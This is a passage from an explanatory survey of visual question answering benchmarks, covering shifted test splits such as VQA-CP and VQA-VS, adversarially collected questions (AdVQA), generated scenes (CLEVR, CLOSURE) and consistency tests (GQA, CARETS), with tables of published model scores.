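Researchers can also keep the image and choose questions for which the habitual answer is wrong. VQA v2 does little of this. Its training and test questions come from the same pool, so a habit learned in training, such as answering "2" to "How many" questions, works just as often in the test. Making such habits fail requires a distribution shift, a difference between the statistics of the training and test data. Researchers first created one for VQA by re-sorting existing questions, and later by paying people to write new questions that a particular model got wrong.

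### Sorting questions by opening and answer

Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, re-sorted VQA v2 into VQA-CP v2 (CP stands for "changing priors"). They pooled the training and validation questions, since the answers to the official test questions are secret. They then grouped the questions by answer and by opening words, using 65 openings such as "What color is the". A "What color is the" question about a white dog therefore went into the same group as one about a white plate, but a different group from one about a black dog.

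A program then assigned whole groups to the new training and test sets. Each time it put a group in the test set, it checked which words from the test groups' openings and answers were still missing from the training set. It then added the unassigned group that contained the most of those words to the training set. Once the test set held about a third of the data, the program put all the remaining groups in the training set.

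Because questions with the same opening and answer are kept together, no combination of opening and answer should appear in both the training and test sets. The most common answer to "What sport" is "tennis" in training and "baseball" in the test. Answers to "What color" are often "white" or "black" in training, while "red" is the most common in the test. But about 99% of the words in the test questions also occur in the training questions, and the 1,000 most common training answers cover 96% of the test answers. Both sets also use the same kind of photographs. A model can therefore learn what red looks like during training, but only from questions with other openings.

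Agrawal, Batra and colleagues trained several models on each dataset and tested them on held-out questions from the same dataset (overall scores in percent).

| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for each opening | 32.06 | 8.76 |
| Question-only network | 43.01 | 15.95 |
| Same network with the image | 51.61 | 19.73 |
| NMN | 51.62 | 27.47 |
| SAN | 52.02 | 24.96 |
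| MCB | 59.71 | 36.33 |

The first row would be zero if annotators always agreed, but some of them gave minority answers that earn partial credit.

MCB, which had won the 2016 VQA Challenge, lost 23 points. Its score on yes/no questions fell from 77.91% to 41.01%. Poor vision alone can't explain a score below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model must have favoured answers that were common in training. Its score fell from 37.47% to 11.96% on number questions, but only from 51.76% to 40.57% on "other" questions. The question-only network scored 7.11% on "other" questions, so MCB must have used the image to get most of its correct answers there.

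A model's score can fall sharply on VQA-CP even if the model uses the images. A model that recognizes their contents imperfectly and fills the gaps with what is usually true will do badly when the answer frequencies reverse, though this strategy is sensible almost everywhere else. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues suggest that future models should fall back on general knowledge, such as the sky usually being blue, when they can't make out the image clearly enough.

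*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* also introduced GVQA, a model based on SAN and designed to resist the shift. GVQA splits the task between two parts. One part detects what is in the image, such as "dog", "black" and "furry". It receives the question without its opening words, so it cannot learn which answers usually follow them. The other part uses the whole question to predict the type of answer needed, such as a colour. For yes/no questions, GVQA extracts the thing to check from the question, such as "shorts", and checks whether it is in the image.

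GVQA scored 31.30% on VQA-CP v2, compared with 24.96% for SAN, and it stayed ahead when the researchers re-drew the split four times. Nearly all of this gain came from yes/no questions, where GVQA scored 57.99% and SAN scored 38.35%. On "other" questions, GVQA was ahead by only 0.4 points. On VQA v2, however, GVQA scored 48.24%, below SAN's 52.02%.

### A random guesser that beats trained models

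VQA-CP became the standard test of whether a VQA model could answer questions without relying on language priors, and scores on it rose quickly. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) argue that much of this progress was an illusion created by three practices.

Most methods exploited the way VQA-CP was built. Among questions that begin with the same words, the answer frequencies in the test set are roughly the inverse of those in the training set, so if "yes" is the usual answer in training, "no" is the usual answer in the test. Many methods discouraged models from giving common training answers, in the hope that they would use the image instead. But a model discouraged from answering "yes" to a yes/no question can only answer "no", which is usually right on VQA-CP whether or not the model used the image.

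The second practice is tuning on the test set. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so almost all researchers used the test set to choose their settings and decide when to stop training. This is a problem on any benchmark, but especially on a shifted test, which is supposed to simulate conditions the developer doesn't know in advance.

Third, to show that a method still worked on ordinary questions, researchers usually retrained the model on VQA v2 and reported that score. But answers in VQA v2 are much more evenly balanced, so a method that inverts answer frequencies has little imbalance to invert there. The score therefore came from a second model that behaved differently from the first.

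To show how far this could go, Teney and colleagues built a guesser that uses only the opening words of the question. It counts how often each answer follows those words in training, then picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to the inverse of its count. If an opening had 95 "yes" answers and five "no" answers in training, the weights would be 1/95 and 1/5, and the guesser would answer "no" 95% of the time. The table compares it with the best published score for each type of question in their survey, and with UpDn, a standard model of the time that works from detected objects.

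| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers, inverted frequencies | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 31.81 |
| Best published result in each column | 72.78 | 31.12 | 47.24 | 52.01 |
| UpDn | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 38.82 |

The guesser beat every published method on yes/no and number questions. It got almost none of the "other" questions right, because they have too many possible answers, but its overall score was still slightly above GVQA's. On 8,000 questions held out from the training data, where frequencies are not inverted, its overall score fell to 24.35%.

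Teney and colleagues add that a simple classifier can tell which of the three answer types a question needs more than 99% of the time. A developer could therefore answer yes/no and number questions at random and use a trained model for the rest. The published totals imply that about 29% of the test questions are yes/no, 15% are number and 56% are "other". If the trained model matched the best published result on "other" questions, the combination would score about 58%, six points above the best complete method in the survey, while ignoring the image for 44% of the questions.

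They also trained UpDn with a simple penalty. They paired each question with a random image and lowered the model's score for the correct answer, since the random image gave no reason to choose it. With the penalty strength that worked best on the test set, UpDn's overall score rose from 38.82% to 55.37%, higher than the score of any published method they list. On questions held out from the training set, its score fell from 64.73% to 54.24%. The customary retraining on VQA v2 would have shown a fall of less than three points, from 59.93% to 57.24%.

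Some of the improvement was probably real. When Teney and colleagues trained and tested on "other" questions alone, where inverting answer frequencies helps little, a milder penalty raised the test score by two points and lowered the held-out score by a little over two. They recommend concentrating on these questions, testing the same trained model on both shifted and ordinary data, and including several kinds of shift in future benchmarks.

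### Nine shifts at once

Si, Meng and colleagues (2022) followed the last recommendation in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*. Their dataset, VQA-VS, also reuses questions from VQA v2 but leaves the answer frequencies in the training data unchanged. They randomly chose 70% of the questions for training, 5% for validation and 25% for an ordinary test. They also selected nine overlapping sets of questions with unusual answers from the ordinary test.

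What counts as unusual depends on the clue that a model might be using. The basic clues are the opening of the question, a keyword in the rest of it and an object in the image. To choose the keyword, Si and colleagues calculate how strongly each word *w* is associated with the answer *a*:

MI(w, a) = log [ f(w, a) / (f(w) × f(a) / K) ]

Here f is the number of questions in which a word, an answer or both occur, and K is the total number of questions. The value is high when the word and the answer occur together much more often than they would by chance, as "banana" and "yellow" do. The same formula determines the object. Three of the nine sets use one clue each, and the other six combine clues, such as two keywords, or an opening and an object.

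For each clue, Si and colleagues group the test questions that share it, such as all those with the keyword "banana". In groups where a few answers dominate, they keep only the questions with less common answers. A model that has learned to say "yellow" whenever a question mentions a banana will fail on these. Favouring the less common answers is also a poor strategy, because the nine sets penalise different habits.

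The methods that did well on VQA-CP did not do well here. The table shows UpDn alone and with three of these methods. In training, LMH gives less weight to questions that can be answered from how common each answer is for their opening words. LPF also gives such questions less weight, and the table includes it at two strengths. SSL adds training examples that pair questions with mismatched images. LXMERT is a different model that learned from a large collection of images and texts before training on VQA.

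| Model | VQA-CP v2 | VQA-VS, mean of nine sets | VQA-VS, ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 41.57 | 46.80 | 65.20 |
| UpDn with LMH | 52.01 | 45.85 | 56.89 |
| UpDn with LPF, weaker | 52.07 | 45.03 | 62.73 |
| UpDn with LPF, stronger | 55.67 | 43.31 | 54.72 |
| UpDn with SSL | 57.59 | 45.62 | 64.81 |
| LXMERT | 47.19 | 53.70 | 72.21 |

Every method added to UpDn raised its VQA-CP score by at least ten points but lowered its average score on VQA-VS. Of the two LPF settings, the stronger one did better on VQA-CP and worse on everything else. LMH improved UpDn's score on only three of the nine VQA-VS sets, by less than a point each. LXMERT, which had no special protection against shortcuts, scored below all of these methods on VQA-CP and above them on all nine VQA-VS sets.

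The results also support the complaint about tuning. When Si and colleagues used the shifted test sets to choose which version of each model to keep, SSL scored 0.24 points above plain UpDn, but when they used ordinary validation questions, it scored 1.18 points below.

LXMERT still had trouble with unusual answers, scoring 72.21% on the ordinary test but 36.46% on the set based on question openings. Shortcuts account for only part of that gap, because unusual answers also have the fewest training examples. Si and colleagues acknowledge that the nine sets overlap, so a low score on one may be due to a different clue, and that the image annotations cover only 81 kinds of object. No set isolates spatial relations.

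### Questions written until a model fails

VQA-CP and VQA-VS only rearrange existing questions. In adversarial collection, people write new questions while a model answers them, and keep trying until it makes a mistake. *Trick Me If You Can* (2018) used this approach for questions about text. Writers saw the model's predictions as they edited, and had to make sure people could still answer the questions.

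Sheng and colleagues applied the method to images in 2021 with a dataset called AdVQA. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a photograph from COCO and typed questions to MoViE+MCAN, the model that had won the 2020 VQA Challenge. They stopped when they thought an answer was wrong or after ten questions, and they could skip a photograph after three failed attempts. They could use a magnifier to examine small details. Finding a question that was verified to fool the model took about five attempts and nearly four minutes on average.

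Two other workers then judged whether the model's answer was wrong and whether the question was valid, meaning that the image was necessary and sufficient to answer it. A third worker settled disagreements. Ten people then answered each remaining question, with "unanswerable" as an option. Workers made 75,669 attempts and said they had fooled the model in 43.71% of them. The checkers confirmed 37.69% of all attempts, which left 28,522 questions.

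Scores on these questions were very low (in percent).

| Model | VQA v2 | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.78 | 91.18 |
| MoViE+MCAN, the copy that workers tried to fool | 73.56 | 10.33 |
| MoViE+MCAN, separately trained copy | 71.36 | 26.64 |
| UNITER, large | 73.57 | 26.94 |
| VisualBERT | 70.37 | 28.70 |
| M4C, which can read text in images | 67.66 | 33.52 |
| BERT, question only | 39.47 | 26.90 |

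People agreed with each other more often on these questions than on VQA v2, so the questions are not unanswerable or badly worded. Sheng and colleagues suggest the questions may be more specific, because writers had to decide clearly whether the model had failed. The validity checks probably helped too.

### What the design forces and what it reveals

This copy of MoViE+MCAN scored only 10.33% because a question entered the dataset only if the model got it wrong. The score is above zero because answers given by a minority of the ten people who answered each question earn partial credit. On questions where all ten agreed, the model scored 0.1%.

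The share of attempts that fooled the model is a better guide to its vulnerability than the score of 10%. Workers did not claim an error in 56% of attempts, and checkers rejected the claim in another 6%, so the model avoided a verified error about three times in five even when people were trying to fool it. This is only roughly comparable with its 73.56% on VQA v2, because human judges accept correct answers that exact matching would reject. Still, being wrong on more than a third of the questions that people devise in a few minutes is a serious weakness.

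The second copy of MoViE+MCAN has the same design as the original but started training from different random values. It scored 16 points higher than the original on AdVQA, although it scored two points lower on VQA v2. Many of the AdVQA questions therefore fooled the original because of chance features of its training run. Sheng and colleagues say the gap may also have arisen because they used AdVQA's validation questions to choose the version of every model except the original.

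The other models' low scores are more informative, because the design did not require them to fail. If their mistakes were unrelated to those of MoViE+MCAN, they should have scored about as well on these questions as on the full set of attempts. Instead, the models that receive both the image and the question and were trained on VQA v2 scored between 25% and 34%, so they share many of its weaknesses. The common training data may be one reason. But Sheng and colleagues report the models' scores only for the questions that fooled the original copy, which makes the models look worse than they would on everything the workers wrote. For example, if the second copy got 90% of the discarded attempts right, it would score about 66% overall.

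The models' overall scores are close to BERT's, but the models were not simply guessing from the question. The scores by type show two opposite effects.

| Model | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for the type | 62.28 | 31.11 | 9.29 |
| BERT, question only | 67.58 | 26.87 | 9.25 |
| VisualBERT | 55.51 | 32.29 | 17.66 |
| M4C | 56.67 | 38.04 | 22.73 |

VisualBERT and M4C receive the image, while BERT receives only the question. They scored at least about twice as high as BERT on "other" questions, but at least ten points lower on yes/no questions. The lower yes/no scores are probably due to the selection of questions that MoViE+MCAN got wrong. The right answer to such a yes/no question is always the opposite of the one MoViE+MCAN gave. A model that picks up the same misleading features of the photograph will tend to give the same wrong answer, but BERT has no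 such tendency because it doesn't use the photograph.

AdVQA also has more number questions than VQA v2 (42% of the test set, compared with 12%) and fewer yes/no questions (18%, compared with 38%). This difference accounts for little of the drop. If the Alibaba system's VQA v2 scores for each question type were weighted by AdVQA's mix, they would average about 76%, five points below its actual VQA v2 score. The content of the questions matters more. Text visible in the photograph supplies the answer to about 15% of the validation questions, which helps explain why M4C came first. Training VisualBERT further on AdVQA's 5,123 validation questions raised its test score by only 4.4 points, so unfamiliarity with the style of the questions was a small part of the problem.

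### Newer models on adversarial questions

Models have improved a great deal since 2021. In *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) tested PaliGemma-3B, a Google model with three billion parameters. Training on VQA v2 raised its score from 54.42% to 86.29% on that dataset's validation questions and from 30.46% to 49.82% on AdVQA. Training on ordinary questions therefore helped with adversarial ones too, but the model's AdVQA score was still 36 points lower. Image resolution may be part of the reason, since the model received images only 224 pixels wide and high, while the people who wrote AdVQA's questions had a magnifier.

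(Huang and colleagues also list a score of 86.21% on VQA-CP, but this is not a test with changed frequencies. They trained on VQA v2's ordinary training set, which has different answer frequencies from VQA-CP's training set and contains some of the VQA-CP test questions.)

*NaturalBench* (2024) provides results for larger models on questions not aimed at any one VQA system. Its makers looked for pairs of similar photographs that image-caption matchers such as CLIP matched to the wrong captions. They had ChatGPT write questions with a different answer for each photograph, and kept a question only if two people agreed on the answers. Each group combines two photographs with two questions, so it has four answers. Guessing gets 50% of single answers right, and all four right in 6.3% of groups.

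| Model | Single answers | All four in a group | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5 | 92.1 | 90.4 |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 47.3 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 39.6 | 44.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.3 | 12.7 | 20.5 |

The last column is the single-answer accuracy raised to the fourth power. The group scores of LLaVA-1.5-7B and GPT-4o fall below it, as happens when models tend to repeat an answer regardless of the image. For o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two figures are nearly equal. Their error rate of about one in six or seven is therefore enough to explain their low group scores, which are not in themselves evidence that they repeat answers. People were wrong one time in 40, so the models were still clearly less accurate than people in 2025. The leading models of 2026 are considerably stronger, and these figures should not be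 used to judge them.

AdVQA would need a similar update to remain a hard test of current models' weaknesses. Sheng and colleagues proposed collecting new questions written to fool each new leading model, because questions chosen to defeat a model from 2020 become less and less useful for finding where its successors fail.

On photographs from the same collection, MoViE+MCAN scored 73.56% on VQA v2, avoided a verified error in 62% of attempts to fool it, and scored 10.33% on the questions that did fool it. Each figure describes its performance on a particular distribution of questions, not its accuracy on visual questions in general, and a harder distribution doesn't guarantee a better measure of vision. Once developers knew how VQA-CP reversed its answer frequencies, they could gain more by reversing their models' answers to match than by improving their models' vision. A shifted test is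 most informative when developers cannot tune to the shift and the same trained model must also do well on ordinary questions.

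## Generated scenes and linked questions

A model that answers an adversarial question wrongly may have misread the question, missed an object, or found the right objects but confused their positions, and the wrong answer alone does not show which. Researchers can narrow down the cause by having a program generate the question, the image or both, because they then know each step that leads to the correct answer. They can also write further questions whose answers follow from the answer to the first, and check whether the model's answers are consistent.

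### Questions built from operations

Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) generated 100,000 images and about a million questions for *CLEVR*. Each image shows three to ten objects. An object can be a cube, sphere or cylinder, in one of two sizes, eight colours and two materials (shiny "metal" or matte "rubber"). The program that places the objects records all their attributes and positions. It also defines "behind" exactly, as further along the camera's viewing direction when that direction is projected onto the ground.

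Each question corresponds to a series of basic operations that a computer can run on this list. For "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?", the steps are:

1. Take all the objects in the scene.
2. Keep the cylinders.
3. Check that there is exactly one.
4. Find everything behind it.
5. Keep the cubes.
6. Check that there is exactly one.
7. Report its colour.

Johnson and colleagues work through this question for a scene with a grey cylinder, a small brown cube in front of it and a large brown cube behind it. Step 4 finds the large cube, and step 7 gives "brown". Since both cubes are brown, a model that ignored the cylinder and the word "behind" would also be right. Johnson and colleagues call the shortest version of a question that still gives the same answer its effective question, which here is "What color is the cube?" The models they tested did worse as the effective question got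 longer, but not as the full question did. Long questions are therefore not always hard, and a right answer does not prove that a model carried out every step.

The generator blocks some of the easier shortcuts. It rejects a question about the cube behind the cylinder if the scene has only one cube, because the cylinder would then be irrelevant. It also selects questions so that the answers within each of 90 question families are about equally common. As a result, a network given only the question scored close to chance when asked for an object's colour, size, material or shape.

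Other regularities remained. The question-only network scored 60% on yes/no questions about whether something exists, and 42% on counting. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a model may be able to guess the answer to an existence question from its length, since a scene is less likely to contain a "large red cube" than a "red cube". Models could also use position as a shortcut. If a question asks about the purple cube in front of the yellow sphere, and only one purple cube is in the front half of the scene, a model can find it without comparing its position with the sphere's. When the researchers left out such questions, the best model did significantly worse at naming attributes, and on existence questions no model did better than a strategy of always giving the most common answer.

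### Scores above people's

In the original CLEVR study, all the models scored about 50% on yes/no questions that compare the attributes of two objects. A year later, *FiLM* (Perez, Strub and colleagues, 2017) reported an overall score of 97.7%, compared with 92.6% for people. The model uses the question to compute two numbers, γ and β, for each feature that a network extracts from the image. It then replaces the feature with γ × feature + β, so the question can strengthen, suppress or reverse that feature.

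| | All questions | Counting | Comparing numbers | Naming an attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only network | 46.8 | 41.7 | 69.8 | 36.8 |
| People | 92.6 | 86.7 | 86.5 | 95.0 |
| FiLM | 97.7 | 94.3 | 96.8 | 99.1 |

The human score is a better measure of accuracy here than on VQA v2, because a program computes the right answer and people who disagree with it have usually made a mistake rather than chosen a different word. FiLM was more accurate than people on these scenes, but it had trained on 700,000 questions from the same generator.

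### New colours for familiar shapes

Johnson and colleagues also made a version called CLEVR-CoGenT to test whether models had learned colour and shape separately. In its training images, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. The test images swap the two sets of colours. Spheres can be any colour in both the training and test images. The training images include every colour and every shape.

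The best model in the original study named the colours of cubes and cylinders correctly 85% of the time with the shape and colour pairings used in training, but only 51% of the time with new pairings. Its accuracy on spheres hardly changed. A model that always named one of a shape's training colours would score zero on the new pairings, so this model overcame the bias about half the time. Johnson and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that models cannot overcome the strong colour biases they learn.

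FiLM's accuracy fell from 98.3% to 75.6% across all question types. Further training on 30,000 examples with the new pairings raised its score on them to 96.9%, but its score on the old pairings dropped to 80.8%. Perez and colleagues also found a partial fix that needed no further training. To count cyan cubes, they took the γ and β values for counting cyan spheres, added those for brown cubes, and subtracted those for brown spheres. Accuracy rose from 71.5% to 80.7% on the one-third of test questions where they could do this. The model had therefore not been using some of the information its image network already carried about the new pairings.

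Later models did better. *Learning to Reason Iteratively and Parallelly for Complex Visual Reasoning Scenarios* (2024) reports the best results on new pairings among the methods it compares. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of such tests, concludes that later methods have reduced these failures but not eliminated them.

Part of the problem may lie in the training questions, which could still mention cyan cubes. Since no training image contained one, models learned from these questions that there were none. In *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA* (2023), Berlot-Attwell, Carrell and colleagues avoided this by removing a combination such as "rubber cylinder" from both the images and the questions. They did this for 29 combinations, one at a time, and measured how much worse models did on the missing combination than on familiar ones.

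For LXMERT, the gap averaged 5–6 points and stopped shrinking as the training set grew. Material and shape can combine in only six ways, and leaving out one of these produced a gap of 7–14 points. When colour was involved, there were 16 or 24 possible combinations, and the gap was usually close to zero. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues conclude that variety in the training data matters more than quantity. They acknowledge that the most varied combinations in CLEVR always involve colour, so the gap may instead be smaller because colour is easier to separate from other attributes. Variety would still help explain why CoGenT, which leaves out eight of the 24 combinations of colour and shape instead of one, was so much harder.

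### Unfamiliar pairs and unfamiliar sentences

The same problem arises with spatial relations. Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (*Systematic Generalization*, 2018) generated small images of five scattered letters or digits, with questions such as "S above T?" Both characters in the question always appear in the image, so a model cannot answer just by recognising them. With 36 characters and four relations, there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version, the training questions paired each first character with only one second character. Models therefore trained on 144 questions, each with thousands of different images, and were tested on the other 4,896.

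FiLM and another general-purpose model, MAC, had error rates below 1% after training on all the pairs. After training with one partner per character, FiLM got 34.7% of the new questions wrong and MAC got 13.7% wrong. Guessing gets about half of them right, so the chance-corrected scores are 0.31 for FiLM and 0.73 for MAC. MAC's error rate fell to 0.5% with 18 partners per character, so variety helped here too.

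One design, a neural module network, was nearly perfect even with a single partner. This kind of network answers a question by joining small trained networks called modules. One module handled the first character, another handled the second, and a third combined their results. When the researchers connected the modules in a chain, the network did barely better than chance on new pairs. When they let training choose between the two arrangements, the outcome depended heavily on which one was more likely at the start. So the successful network got the structure of the questions from its designers and did not learn it by itself.

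*CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) keeps the CLEVR images and recombines parts of the questions. CLEVR includes phrases such as "the same size as the brown cube" and questions that compare two objects, but never both in one question. CLOSURE combines them, as in a question that asks whether the rubber object that is the same size as the grey cylinder is the same colour as a tiny shiny block. CLOSURE has seven tests of this kind, which use phrases like "the same size as" where CLEVR uses only spatial phrases, such as "left of the cube".

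The table gives scores for MAC before and after training on 252 CLOSURE questions, and for two systems that translate a question into a program. NS-VQA runs the program on a list of the objects in the image. Vector-NMN is a module network, and its scores are from runs in which it received the correct program.

| Where the "same size" phrase appears | MAC | MAC, 252 examples | NS-VQA | Vector-NMN, correct program |
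|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence question, around a spatial phrase | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.3 | 98.5 |
| Existence question, inside a spatial phrase | 76.8 | 95.6 | 97.3 | 98.7 |
| Comparison | 65.3 | 80.7 | 96.1 | 98.5 |
| Comparison with a spatial phrase | 66.2 | 83.3 | 95.4 | 98.4 |
| Joined to a spatial phrase by "and" | 63.7 | 93.0 | 33.3 | 86.3 |
| Joined to a simple phrase by "or" | 75.2 | 91.3 | 69.5 | 91.5 |
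| Joined to a spatial phrase by "or" | 70.4 | 88.4 | 50.4 | 88.6 |

MAC's 65.3% on comparisons is worse than it looks. These are yes/no questions, so the chance-corrected score is only 0.31.

NS-VQA scores 99.8% on CLEVR, and only its translator from questions to programs is trained in this experiment. Its failures with "and" and "or" therefore come from errors in translating the question, not from vision. But language can't explain every failure, because an older module network did worse on six of the seven tests than on ordinary CLEVR questions even when it had the correct programs. Results also varied widely between training runs of the same model, with a standard deviation of 25 points for MAC on the "and" test.

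### Questions that imply one another

In everyday photographs, no program knows where everything is. Hudson and Manning (2019), in *GQA*, worked instead from scene graphs, which are lists, originally made by people, of the objects in a photograph, their attributes and their relations. From these, a program generated 22 million questions about 113,000 photographs. Hudson and Manning then selected 1.7 million so that common answers were less dominant, while keeping their order of frequency. (GQA-spatial, a later test of prepositions, uses photographs from this dataset.)

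Because the program has a representation of each question's meaning, it can also identify when the answer to one question implies the answer to another. If there is a red apple to the left of the white plate, then the plate is to the right of the apple, and there is a red fruit to the left of the plate. For each question that a model answers correctly, GQA's consistency score measures the model's accuracy on the questions whose answers follow, and then averages the results.

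| | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Question-only network | 41.07 | 68.68 |
| MAC | 54.06 | 81.59 |
| People | 89.3 | 98.4 |

The question-only network was consistent more than two thirds of the time without access to the images, which casts doubt on Hudson and Manning's argument that consistency is harder to achieve by guessing than accuracy is. Many of the implied questions are yes/no questions, which are easier to guess. Also, when the network guesses a colour correctly, the object is probably a typical one, so guesses about related questions are likely to be right too. MAC leads the question-only network by 13 points on both measures. MAC's consistency of 82% is therefore weaker evidence of visual understanding than it appears, and a blind score is as necessary for consistency as for accuracy.

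### Right answers with wrong supporting answers

In *SQuINTing at VQA Models*, Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues looked for questions in VQA v2 that need some knowledge or reasoning, such as "Is the banana ripe enough to eat?" Workers then wrote 238,000 sub-questions, which are simpler questions about the picture that a person would need to answer first, such as "Are the bananas mostly green or yellow?" To check that these covered what mattered, the researchers gave other people the sub-questions and their answers but no image. For 89.3% of the main questions, at least two out of three people could then give the answer, compared with 52% when they had neither the image nor the sub-questions.

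They tested a model called Pythia on pairs of main question and sub-question (in percent of pairs).

| | Sub-question right | Sub-question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Main question right | 50.05 | 19.73 |
| Main question wrong | 17.40 | 12.83 |

When Pythia got the main question right, it also got the sub-question right 71.7% of the time (50.05 / (50.05 + 19.73)). In the other 28%, it may have relied on a shortcut or been lucky. But a wrong answer to the sub-question doesn't prove bad reasoning, because Pythia may have used a different clue, such as black spots on the banana.

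In the full table, Pythia got 50.05 + 17.40 = 67.5% of all the sub-questions right. If its main answers and sub-answers had been unrelated, it would also have scored about 67.5% on the sub-questions that followed a correct main answer. It scored only four points higher than that. A correct answer about whether a banana is ripe is therefore weak evidence that Pythia can also tell what colour the banana is.

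Selvaraju and colleagues then trained Pythia on sub-questions and encouraged it to attend to the same parts of the image for a main question and its sub-question. Consistency rose from 71.7% to 76.8%, while accuracy on the main questions barely changed. But accuracy on all the sub-questions also rose, to 73.2%, so consistency was less than four points higher. On a balanced set of sub-questions, meant to prevent models from exploiting common answers, consistency rose only from 75.67% to 75.76%. The training therefore made Pythia better at answering sub-questions, but there is little evidence that Pythia connected them more closely to the main questions.

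### Pairs with small changes

*CARETS* (Jimenez, Russakovsky and Narasimhan, 2022) uses simpler links. It pairs a question about a photograph from GQA with a version in which the question or the image is slightly altered. In four of the six tests, the answer should stay the same: when the question is reworded, when "a van or a truck" becomes "a truck or a van", when a specific word such as "jacket" becomes a general one such as "clothes" or the reverse, and when irrelevant parts of the image are blurred or hidden. In the other two, the answer should change because the new question contains a negation or an opposite, such as "long" for "short".

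Besides accuracy, Jimenez and colleagues report pair accuracy and self-consistency. Self-consistency is the share of pairs in which the two answers stay the same or change as they should, whether or not they are correct. Suppose three models each answer ten pairs of yes/no questions, and the right answer is the same within each pair:

| Model | Pairs both right | Pairs one right | Pairs both wrong | Accuracy | Self-consistency | Pair accuracy |
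|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 2 | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| B | 6 | 4 | 0 | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| C, always "yes" | 5 | 0 | 5 | 50% | 100% | 50% |

A and B are equally accurate, but B's answers depend on how the question is put. C is perfectly consistent and ignores the image. For yes/no questions, the three measures are related:

pair accuracy = accuracy − (1 − self-consistency) / 2

This is because each inconsistent pair contains exactly one right answer, which counts towards accuracy but not towards pair accuracy.

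LXMERT scored 52.3% on the negation test, with a self-consistency of 28.1%. (One table in *CARETS* gives the 28.1% for opposites, but the text and another table assign it to negation.) The formula predicts a pair accuracy of 16.4%, close to the reported 17.0%. LXMERT usually gave the same answer to both questions in a pair, such as one asking whether a photograph shows any apples and one asking whether it shows none, so one of its two answers had to be right. Random guessing would also score about 50%, but its answers would be consistent about half the time. LXMERT was mostly ignoring the negation. The order of options also affected LXMERT, whose self-consistency on that test was 71.0%, compared with 98.8% for people.

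LXMERT could learn these constructions. Jimenez and colleagues enlarged its training data by about a tenth, adding 95,000 questions made from the same templates as the test. Its pair accuracy on negation rose from 17.0% to 83.6%, while its accuracy on GQA stayed at about 70.6%. A model can therefore pass even a test of linked questions by training on questions in the same format, without getting better at answering questions about photographs in general.

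### Transfer, and the human standard

Models that do well on generated questions often do poorly on questions people write. Without further training, FiLM scored 56.6% on questions that people wrote about CLEVR images, 41 points below its score on the generated questions. Training on about 18,000 of the human-written questions raised its score on them to 75.9%. The images came from the same generator, so new words and ideas must account for much of the gap. In Hudson and Manning's experiments, MAC scored 52.1% on VQA questions after training on GQA, but 68.3% after training on VQA itself.

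In *COVR*, Bogin, Gupta and colleagues (2021) tested recombination with generated questions about sets of real photographs. In 21 experiments, they removed all or nearly all questions of a certain kind from training, and the models generalised poorly in ten of them. When the new questions only paired familiar words in new ways, the model VisualBERT scored 69.3%, close to the 71.0% it reached with ordinary training data. But when training included questions like "Is the table dark or tan?" and none of the form "Is the towel pink?", it scored 0.0% on the missing form, compared with 75.4% after ordinary training. The model was probably naming colours instead of answering "yes" or "no", since poor vision cannot explain a score of zero on yes/no questions.

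Generated answers can also be wrong when the photographs' annotations are incomplete. Human checkers rejected 17% of the questions that Bogin and colleagues generated for evaluation. CLEVR avoids this problem by listing every object in each scene, which is possible only because its scenes are so simple.

People aren't perfectly consistent either. In *CARETS*, their self-consistency ranged from 88.5% to 98.8% across the six tests, even though each human answer was a majority vote of five workers. Their accuracy on negation was 78%, ten points below LXMERT's after its extra training. A few contradictions therefore don't prove that a model lacks visual understanding, and its consistency is better judged against that of people answering the same pairs. These scores measure consistency across different questions about a scene, not whether a model repeats its answer when asked the same question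 again.

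## Photographs that differ only in where things are

A program that generates scenes can move one object and leave everything else alone. Kamath and colleagues did the same with a camera. For What'sUp, the test with the mug and the table, they put the camera on a tripod and photographed pairs of household objects, moving one object between shots and changing as little else as possible. This gave them 820 photographs in 205 sets of four. In subset A, an object is on, under, left of or right of a table, chair or armchair. Subset B uses a black tabletop, with one object to the left or right of another, behind it or in front of it. (They give subset A 408 photographs and subset B 412, but their percentages only fit the reverse, which is also how later studies count them.)

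Everyday photographs rarely show such arrangements. When the researchers searched Google Images for a mug under a table, or to the left or right of one, they found no accurate results. To photograph another set, they had to coax a dog onto a table with treats.

Each photograph comes with four captions that differ only in the preposition, and the model has to choose the right one. Every preposition is right equally often, so a model that reads only the captions scores 25%, the same as guessing. Earlier spatial tests were easier to guess from the text alone. On the spatial questions in VALSE, a benchmark of everyday photographs, the text-only language model GPT-1 scored 27 points above chance.

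Kamath and colleagues also made two larger tests from existing photographs, COCO-spatial with 2,687 images and GQA-spatial with 1,451. Each image has only two captions, always with opposite prepositions, because an object in an everyday scene can be both above and to the left of another. Some captions place a single object in the left, right, top or bottom half of the picture.

GQA has many questions about position, but more than 92% of its validation questions test several skills at once. One example asks whether there is a woman to the left of the person wearing a wetsuit. A model that finds no woman anywhere can correctly answer "no" without comparing positions. If it answers wrongly, it may have failed to recognise the wetsuit. A model can therefore score well on such questions even if it is bad at telling left from right. GQA-spatial keeps only the questions that test position alone.

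### BLIP on the three tests

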